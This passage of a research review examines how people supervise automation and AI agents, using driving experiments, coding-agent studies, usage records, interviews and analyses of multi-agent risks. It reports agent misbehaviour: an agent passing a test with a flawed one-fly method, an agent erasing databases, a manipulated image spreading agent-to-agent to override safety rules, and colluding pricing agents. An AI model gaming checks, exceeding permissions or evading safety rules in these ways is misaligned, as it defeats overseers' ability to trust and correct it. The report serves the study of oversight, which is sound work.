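| Performance when it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve performance while the automation worked and to worsen performance after it failed. The results for workload and awareness were less consistent. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Awareness declined in five, improved in two and did not change in four.

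The losses were largest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. In six experiments that included this change, the average tau for performance was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay aware of a situation by choosing actions in it. Where it matters that people can take over, they recommend leaving them some part in choosing and carrying out actions. The benefits software already goes beyond analysing information, because it proposes an outcome for every claim.

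The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. The results for the individual experiments indicate that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. The same team ran both, and two of its members also co-wrote the meta-analysis.

Jamieson and Skraaning have the same doubts about these 18 studies as about such models, although they consider the selection reasonable. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, and that researchers should build up knowledge from complex settings instead of deducing it from simpler ones.

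Even if the trade-off holds in real workplaces, more automation can be the better choice. Suppose a more autonomous version of the benefits software cuts the office's ordinary mistakes from 20 a day to 10. But when the software fails badly, officials who are out of practice let 3,000 wrong letters go out before they recover, compared with 500 under the old version. If such a failure happens once every 400 working days, the office makes 7,000 mistakes in that time with the new version and 8,500 with the old one. If it happens every 200 days, the new version is worse, with 5,000 mistakes against 4,500. At either rate, a bad failure produces six times as many wrong letters with the new version, and that matters more than the average if the damage could be irreversible.

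### Drivers who watched and did not act

People get a clear sign that they need to take over when automation breaks down completely, but not when it runs smoothly towards a mistake. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied the second situation with 106 Volvo Cars employees on a test track.

Each participant supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car for about 30 minutes. The car in front then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag. This left the participant about three seconds to brake or steer.

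The first 30 participants received only brief instructions, and their car braked by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at some point, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one steered before the automatic braking began.

For the other 76, the car did not brake. They had clearer instructions about their responsibilities, and the car reminded them to watch the road if their attention wandered.

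| Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Written manual | Watch the road | 5 |
| 30 | Classroom training | Watch the road | 7 |
| 30 | Classroom training | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. The reminders did keep drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Drivers in the classroom training had also heard that the car would not detect some obstacles and that they would have to brake or steer around them. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Several drivers had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

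An earlier warning didn't prevent this either. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane for each of the 16 drivers with the written manual, and six of them did nothing. About 15 minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag.

The car could not avoid a bag in the road, which an ordinary driver can do easily. It followed another car well enough to convince some people that it could do more. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in it at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some who crashed may have cited trust to explain why they had done nothing.

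The participants also knew they were in a test, with a safety driver in the car and no other traffic. Some said hitting the object probably would not have been dangerous. Nobody drove the same route manually for comparison, so the experiment can't show how many of the crashes were due to automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, includes that comparison. People first braked or steered significantly later when supervising the automation than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. How soon they first looked at the hazards did not differ consistently, which fits the Volvo finding that people can see a danger without realising they have to deal with it.

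More autonomy may also affect attention by freeing people to do other things. The 2014 review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* found that drivers' awareness of the situation was lower than in manual driving when they took up unrelated tasks. Highly automated cars make such tasks possible, but adaptive cruise control only regulates speed and distance, so the driver still has to watch the road. For partly automated cars, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on workload and glances away from the road as mixed.

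Drivers cope much better when a car warns them in time to take over. In a related test-track experiment, the car gave this warning before roadworks came into view, and all the drivers took over without crashing. But a car can only give the warning if it detects that it is approaching something it can't handle. A weak system that doesn't detect its own limits may therefore be harder to supervise than a better one that does.

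### Supervising agents that write code and use computers

Coding agents let researchers study supervision in office work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to supervise an agent that wrote code directly into their files. Each person had six short tasks. In two of them, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a mistake that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the mistake was hidden and the code passed the check. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

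Participants easily found the mistakes that made the check fail, but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden ones. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a hidden mistake in place, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had simply accepted the code. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this mistake, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily expose it. The table shows how far participants got with the hidden mistakes.

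| What participants did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the mistake | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the mistake | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

The last row includes two mistakes that participants fixed without going through all the earlier steps. In five other tasks, participants had evidence of the mistake on their screens but did not recognise what it meant. Similarly, the official in the benefits office could see a wrong total beside a correct payslip and still approve the draft.

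After seeing the results of their first three solutions, participants fixed about half of the hidden mistakes in the second round, up from 28 per cent, although practice may account for some of the improvement. They recognised more of the mistakes but did not check more often. Their confidence hardly changed and was high whether or not they had fixed the mistake.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all the tasks, participants were no better at finding hidden mistakes after a visible failure than before one.

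Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden mistakes, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this pattern holds more widely, the weaker debugging skills that Shen and Tamkin found among people who learned with AI would also make them worse supervisors.

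An employer who judged diligence by keystrokes could misjudge who was supervising well. People who fixed a hidden mistake spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, though fixing it presumably took some of the extra time. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

These results don't show that the agent's autonomy caused participants to miss mistakes. The agent had the same freedom in every task, and no group wrote the code by hand for comparison. Programmers also overlook mistakes in their own work. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the hidden mistakes in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest, so a different set of tasks could have produced a very different average.

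Clearer displays may save time without improving people's judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies on an agent that operates a computer and records its steps. A new way of presenting this record helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

Supervising an agent can also make people more careful. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined "dark patterns", web designs that manipulate users, for example by hiding terms or preselecting an option. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. They often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This caution is sensible for someone buying a single item online, but an official who applied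 it to 400 claims a day would soon build up a backlog.

The same participants tended to focus on the route the agent had chosen and notice less of the rest of the page. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

### Approval, plans and interruption

Designers have proposed several ways to give supervisors more control. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes five:

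- a preview of the agent's plan
- confirmation of particular steps
- a way to interrupt the agent or take over
- explanations of its actions
- a preference for actions that people can reverse

It suggests that low-risk steps may need only a log and a later check, while high-impact actions should generally require a preview or approval. These are design recommendations, and the experiments on supervision give reasons to doubt that any one of them is enough.

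Approving every step gives a supervisor more chances to stop the agent, but no more evidence that it has made a mistake. In the refund task, a participant could have approved each line of code without noticing that one was missing. People may also stop reading what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 42.1 per cent said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

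Asking people to approve only the important steps works only if someone correctly decides which steps are important. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, OpenAI's web agent Operator asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but it also chose between several valid options without asking, which frustrated participants. A customer may then approve a purchase without ever seeing the alternatives, which gives the agent a modest form of agenda control.

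Reading an agent's plan before it acts can reveal that the agent has misunderstood its instructions. In the refund task, reading the plan would have helped only if the plan explained how the code would treat refunds and the reader noticed the omission. A plan also can't reveal mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out.

Being able to interrupt a system helps only if the supervisor knows when to do it. Every driver in the Volvo experiments could brake or steer at any time. When an agent acts quickly, the chance to intervene may pass before the supervisor understands what is happening. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents that act in digital and physical environments, points out that asking a person after an irreversible action notifies them but gives them no control over it.

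The same review argues that tests of human oversight should measure whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and whether they put things right. We learn little about any of these from the presence of an approval button. The review suggests that human involvement is often most valuable at important decisions and when something unusual happens, but adds that the right threshold for involving people is unknown, especially when one person supervises many agents. Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary approval, plan review or interruption, so their experiment can't help set that threshold.

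### Trained staff, rare failures and hidden work

Many participants in these experiments had little or no experience of the job they were supervising, whereas a pilot trains for emergencies and an engineer may have colleagues who review the same code. In the meta-analysis, the trade-off was similar for experts and novices, but only three of the 18 experiments used experts, too few to settle whether expertise makes a difference.

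Failures were also much more common than they would be in most real work. Two-thirds of the coding tasks contained a mistake, and the Volvo drivers met an obstacle their car could not handle after about 35 kilometres. Most people would soon stop relying on a product that failed so often. As with the experiments on advice, it is hard to say how people would respond if mistakes were rare. Higher stakes might make people more careful. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks had felt unimportant and that a serious task would have prompted more checking.

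Findings from cars and cockpits could also be too optimistic about agents in one respect and too pessimistic in another. Anyone who looks at the road can see a rubbish bag in it, but people notice a missing refund only if they think to test for it. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. An agent that produces tidy code and passes the available checks may similarly hide its mistakes.

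But most office work doesn't have to take effect within three seconds. A company can leave an agent's code in a file for a week while two people test it, and ask a third person to write the tests without seeing the code. If it lets the agent change a live database or send payments immediately, it loses that time, and its supervisors are in a position much closer to that of the Volvo drivers.

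## Records and fieldwork on AI agents in use

A company that has a week to check an agent's work may not use that time. Companies that sell agents can see from their records how much freedom customers give the agents and how often anyone steps in. These records cover far more people than an experiment could, and those people are doing their own work. But nobody has planted mistakes in that work, so researchers can rarely tell from the records whether someone was right to let an action through. Researchers can learn more about how people decide by interviewing them or observing them at work, though only for a few people at a time.

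### What users of a coding agent approve and interrupt

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads files, edits code and runs commands. By default it asks the user to approve each action, which puts the user in the loop. Users who switch to automatic approval are on the loop instead.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. It counts interruptions per turn. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question, or the user stops it.

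| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation for why experienced users interrupt more is that they supervise differently. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, but those who have switched to automatic approval can only intervene by interrupting. If experienced users were just paying less attention, we might expect them to interrupt less as well.

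The second arrangement can make better use of a user's attention, provided the user can tell which actions could do damage. Suppose an agent takes ten actions and the user has five minutes to supervise them. If she approves each action separately, she has 30 seconds for each, including those that only open a file. If she lets the harmless ones through and checks only the two that could do damage, she has two and a half minutes for each.

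Anthropic describes the pattern as "some form of active monitoring" and argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is consistent with what happens when reviewers receive more cases than they can handle.

The evidence for active monitoring is weaker than the argument for it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and this is the only reason that clearly involves someone noticing a problem with the work. Another 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7 per cent, users already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7 per cent they wanted to take the next step themselves.

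The two averages could also come from different sessions. Suppose experienced users never interrupt the 40 per cent of sessions that run on automatic approval, but interrupt 15 per cent of turns in the rest. If every session has the same number of turns, the overall rate is still 9 per cent, yet users are neglecting the sessions they approve automatically. The averages can't rule this out, though it seems less likely than Anthropic's explanation, because new users mostly approve by hand and interrupt only 5 per cent of turns.

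Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The records don't show how many mistakes users should have stopped in the other 91 per cent of turns.

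### How long agents run, and who makes the decisions

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026 that threshold had risen steadily to over 45 minutes. It did not jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent or given it more ambitious work, and the product itself improved.

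The trend partly reversed after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Time is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work without approval in fewer minutes. Still, Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, autonomy could increase considerably even if models became no more capable, because users would only have to change a setting.

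Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Interventions may have fallen because the agent needed less help, or because staff checked its work less. The success rate also relies on Claude's own judgments of whether the tasks had succeeded.

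Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may be least involved in the work that is hardest to understand. Claude made these classifications too, and it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

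Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether a person checked the result later. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often run the code to see if it works. Lawyers and doctors may have no comparable way to check results, so their supervision of agents could develop differently.

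Agents can also limit their own autonomy by asking for help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of the cases where it stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches. The user then decides, but the agent has chosen the options. Asking for help also depends on the agent recognising when it is uncertain, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

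A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines which decisions people keep, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and when the work was finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

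The share of planning decisions a person makes is a poor measure of whether she controls the result, because a mistake in execution can defeat the plan, as it did in Dissanayake and colleagues' refund task. Many people would still consider it sensible to do the planning and leave the execution to an agent, much as a client does with a builder.

The user may also have too much to read, because an agent can easily write faster than she reads. Each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A typical prompt produces less, because long turns raise the average, but half of all turns in the earlier study finished within about 45 seconds.

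Users with more expertise in the task delegated more. A prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Novices' sessions ended in what Anthropic calls verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for intermediate and more expert users. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19 per cent of the time and everyone else did so 5 to 7 per cent of the time. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other differences.

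The expertise that mattered was knowledge of the problem, which is different from knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other occupations. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert even if she has never used its programming language.

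These results suggest that people who understand a task can give an agent more freedom and still get what they want. However, the measures of expertise and success overlap. Expertise was judged partly by what a user asked Claude to verify, and verified success required evidence such as passing tests, so a user who asked for tests could score higher on both. Success also meant that the user achieved her aim as far as the classifier could determine from the transcript, so an undetected mistake could still count as a success.

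### How developers check an agent's work

The records can't show what people were looking at when they approved or interrupted an agent's actions. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about this in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. All of them used agents for work at least weekly, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

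The developers described four kinds of oversight work:

- A priori control: before assigning a task, they set limits and gave the agent standing instructions.
- Co-planning: they worked out a plan with the agent, divided the task into small pieces and sometimes wrote the most difficult part themselves.
- Real-time monitoring: they watched the agent work and stepped in if necessary.
- Post hoc review: they examined and corrected the result afterwards.

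Much of the work of supervising an agent happens before it starts. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, a sensible precaution, since Replit's coding agent has erased databases. Another had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere in the project. Someone who spends an hour planning and then approves everything automatically may look careless in Anthropic's records, even though she has supervised the agent carefully. These accounts support the more favourable interpretation of automatic approval.

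Participants' accounts of monitoring support it less. They rarely watched agents in real time, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. This is consistent with Anthropic's sample, in which 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stalled or excessive. Someone who interrupts an agent may therefore have noticed only how long it was running, without knowing what it was doing.

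Some developers also found that correcting an agent midway didn't work, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that participants monitored agents so little because they assigned small tasks that agents finished quickly. People who run agents for hours might watch them more closely or do something else in the meantime.

The developers reviewed the agent's work more thoroughly when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on an exact account of how it worked. Another, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was content to let the agent "run wild". Dividing limited attention this way is reasonable as long as nobody later turns the prototype into a product.

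Reviewing was harder because the developers had not written the code. One spent a long time trying to change a font size. When they asked an agent to fix a problem, they felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code. If each review takes 20 minutes and the agent needs three rounds of corrections, the developer spends 80 minutes on four reviews.

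Participants took shortcuts to save time. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's outputs and summaries for signs of trouble. When they were unfamiliar with the subject, they simply trusted the agent.

Trusting an agent with work the user doesn't understand is the most troubling of these, because more time would not help. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". Another developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when the answers agreed. But two agents can miss the same errors, just as a doctor and an AI system can when they judge the same X-ray.

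Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can check. That seems fair, particularly when the shortcut is relying on tests. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests and guaranteed that they captured every requirement, nobody would need to read the code. This would be informed delegation, since people would exercise their judgement when writing or reviewing the tests. But in the refund task, the code passed its check and was still wrong. The interviews give no estimate of how often developers' shortcuts let such mistakes through.

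### Right answers from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, gives more detail on what shortcuts can miss. It describes fieldwork at a fruit fly laboratory with biologists and computer scientists who test agents on ordinary tasks in computational biology. The field notes the report cites date from October to December 2025. The team sets a task, runs an agent and examines its output and logs. Because the team is looking for failures, it probably finds more of them than a scientist who only wants a result.

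In one task, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated each fly's average speeds and then averaged those across the group. Instead, it used data from only one fly. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed.

Suppose three flies move at 6, 10 and 14 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 10, and an agent that measures only the second fly also gets 10. If the second and third flies swap speeds in the next recording, the average is still 10 but the agent gets 14. A test that checks only the final number can therefore pass a faulty method that happens to give the right answer. The team found the problem by reconstructing what the agent had done.

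Skimming can work well for someone who knows the subject. In another task, agents had to determine when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. Only someone who knows how flies walk would think of this quick check.

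The same plot can look normal even when every label is off by one frame of video. This can happen when an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. The code still runs without an error. Ryo knew about this problem and could look for it, but a scientist who had never handled such data might take the plausible plot as confirmation.

The team also debated how much of the method to put in the instructions. A detailed prompt leaves the agent fewer chances to choose a bad method, but one member worried that it could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a short prompt than with a detailed one, but the detailed prompt cost more to run. Similarly, ordinary users can keep control of the method by spelling out every step, but then they have done much of the work they wanted to delegate.

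Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can observe what it does and have real control over it. They think the builders of the systems they have observed put more effort into ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, than into helping users understand what has happened. They cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five agents, had to name the two US cities farthest apart among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

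A user in this position can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure that others did more to cause. The benefits official, whose name is on every letter, is in a similar position. Passi and Singh's evidence comes from specialists who had logs, time and a professional reason to look closely, and even they thought at first that the agent with the single fly had succeeded.

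### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

A developer can check an AI's work by running tests, and a biologist can compare a result with what she knows about flies, but someone who asks an AI assistant whether to leave a partner has much less to check the answer against. *Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of harm in such conversations, using 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's service for the general public.

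The researchers used Clio, a privacy-preserving analysis tool, to rate conversations for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". In reality distortion, a conversation could lead the user to hold false beliefs. In value judgement distortion, the user delegates moral judgements to the assistant. In action distortion, the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values.

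The paper illustrates the differences with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure him into ranking economic needs above the environment, against his own values. Or he might understand the facts and know what he values, but the public comment he asks the assistant to write might not express his position.

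The researchers rated potential because a transcript seldom shows what a user values or what they did afterwards. Of the three, reality distortion was the most common at the severe level, appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. The rate may still matter because so many people use AI. The paper puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week and the rate were exactly one in a thousand, 800,000 conversations a week would qualify. This is only an illustration, because the rate comes from a different product and is an upper limit.

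Disempowerment potential was concentrated in areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest. The assistant gave them exact messages and advice on when to send them, and users appeared to send the messages with little or no change before asking for the next one. Some people later regretted sending the assistant's messages, saying things like "it wasn't me". They had full authority over what they sent, and the assistant did not need to be better than people at courtship for them to let it choose the words.

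The study does not count deskilling as disempowerment unless the lost skill affects people's ability to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. By this definition, a driver who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing important. The researchers could examine only single conversations, so they could not observe someone losing confidence in their own judgement over a year.

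The researchers found that, among conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models appeared at about that time, but the researchers don't attribute the increase to the new models. The people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have grown more trusting.

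Users also rated these conversations more positively than average. A company that relied on such ratings could therefore mistake users' loss of judgement for good service. It may also be that many people want someone else to decide, in which case the ratings accurately reflect what they want at the time.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems reinforce each other, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more than a person can follow, and people tire of approving and take shortcuts. Extended use of AI also weakens the skills and critical thinking they need to supervise agents. If developers then train agents on people's approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

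The paper offers no new data and relies on earlier research, including Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*. It also cites the interviews with developers and the laboratory fieldwork. Passi co-wrote this paper and both of those studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Records and fieldwork support the claim that agents produce more than users can follow. The logs from Magentic-One and the output of Claude Code would take much longer to read than most users could spare. The interviews also provide direct evidence that people take shortcuts. Fatigue is harder to establish, because people may approve automatically when they are tired of checking or when the agent has earned their trust. Fatigue alone would probably also make users interrupt the agent less, but they interrupted it more often as they gained experience.

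None of these studies shows that anyone's skills declined. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed each developer once, and Anthropic's records contain no test of what users can do without the agent. Developers found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, but a colleague's code is also harder to understand than one's own. The developer who trusted an agent with Go had no skill in that language to begin with. The deskilling experiments give Mitchell and colleagues better support, but they mostly test people who are learning something new, over hours rather than years.

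It is also unclear whether such a decline would come from supervision itself or from lack of practice. A developer who spent all day reviewing colleagues' code would also get less practice at writing it. Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with people who both use an agent and oversee it, and for these people the two causes are hard to separate. The distinction matters to an employer because, if the cause is lack of practice, working regularly without AI could restore lost skills even if the employee continued to supervise agents.

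Anthropic's findings suggest that people who know more about a task get better results from an agent, so a person who lost that knowledge would probably get worse ones. This makes the predicted decline in expertise more worrying, but it isn't evidence that the decline is happening.

The best evidence for the feedback loop is that users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater disempowerment potential. *Who's in Charge?* also reports that a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which responses people will like, sometimes gave the more disempowering response a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. These results come from chat, and approving an agent's next command is a different kind of judgement. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility that would arise if developers treated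 approvals as evidence of success.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference is real, but the developers had already adapted by setting smaller tasks, planning more carefully and learning which mistakes to expect. An experienced user might therefore supervise agents better than a new user, even if she writes less code than she used to.

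Researchers could test this by planting known mistakes in an agent's work, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for detecting when a reviewer's judgement is slipping. They could measure how many serious mistakes the same people caught in their 50th and 750th sessions, and compare them with similar people who had kept working without agents. If users caught fewer as they approved more automatically, and the comparison group did not decline, that would support Mitchell and colleagues. If users caught as many or more, Anthropic's account of better-targeted supervision would be more convincing.

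## Analyses and simulations of connected systems

Developers who supervise a coding agent can often check its work before it affects anyone else. They have less chance to do so when an organisation connects the agent to its bank account, its databases and other agents. Much of the evidence about such connections comes from analyses and simulations, which can show how a mistake would spread but not how often this happens.

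### One payment in three arrangements

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle suppliers' invoices, and the agent misreads $4,800 as $48,000. At first, the agent only drafts payments, and a clerk sees each draft beside its invoice before she sends the payment. If she spots the extra zero, she deletes the draft before any money is sent.

The company then lets the agent send payments itself, so its outputs become actions. The clerk now sees the payment in a list of completed ones. She can stop it only if she notices it before the bank processes it. After that, she depends on the supplier to return $43,200.

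Finally, the company connects the payment agent to two others. A purchasing agent now reads the invoices and tells the payment agent what to pay, and a stock agent watches the payments. The stock agent takes the $48,000 payment as a sign that ten times as many parts are coming, and cancels the next three months' orders. The clerk sees only a payment that matches its instruction, because the misread invoice is in another system. If she switches off the payment agent, the stock agent can go on cancelling orders. She may recover the money, but by then other customers may have bought the parts.

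The payment agent already acts without approval in the second arrangement, and the third gives it no more autonomy. The mistake becomes harder to see, stop and reverse only because of the added connections.

### How connections make mistakes worse

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. One agent may only be able to change suppliers' bank details, and another only to pay suppliers on file, but together they can send money to anybody. Companies have long divided such duties between two employees so that neither can steal alone. This works only if the second employee checks what the first has done, so the division doesn't protect a company whose payment agent treats the other agent's messages as instructions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the term "emergent agency" for goals or capabilities that arise when people combine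 systems that are innocuous by themselves.

Mistakes can also accumulate when one system's output becomes another's unexamined input. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older language model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. The average loss at each step was about 6 per cent, so someone comparing consecutive versions would have found most of the facts intact. Newer models would probably lose less, and instructions to write for teenagers or add humour encouraged some of the changes.

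A harmful message spreads much faster if each system passes it to others. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues in which a single manipulated image could make AI agents ignore their safety rules, and the agents passed it on in routine exchanges. In networks of up to a million agents, the number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only logarithmically with its size. If the number of affected agents starts at one and doubles every minute, it reaches about a million in 20 minutes. A person who noticed after ten minutes would find about 1,000 affected agents. If she needed another ten minutes to work out how to stop the spread, nearly all the others would be affected by then.

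People can receive more messages than they can review, even when none is false or malicious. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that a million coherent submissions that break no rules could overwhelm a public agency. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 83,000 hours, or nearly 50 years of one person's work. They argue that such failures don't require AI to replace human labour or thought entirely, because making text easier to produce is enough to cause them.

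Connections also make a system more expensive to remove. Suppose the payment agent's mistakes cost the company $1,000 a week, and rebuilding each process that relies on the agent would cost $5,000. With two such processes, replacing the agent pays for itself in ten weeks, but with 40 it takes nearly four years, so a sensible manager may keep a system she knows is faulty. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems may start to interact more with each other than with people, for reasons such as speed and cost, and so take on a more central role than anyone intended.

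Most of these mechanisms do not depend much on how capable the AI is. The payment agent, for example, caused trouble by misreading a number. Hammond and colleagues write mainly about advanced agents, but they acknowledge that the critical problem is sometimes the agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than their objectives.

### Failures between agents

Hammond and colleagues divide failures into three types according to what the agents are trying to do and what people want from them:

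- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two payment agents in one company might each conclude that the other has not paid an invoice, and pay it twice.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent might both hold out for a better price until the buyer's factory runs out of parts.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Two suppliers' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high.

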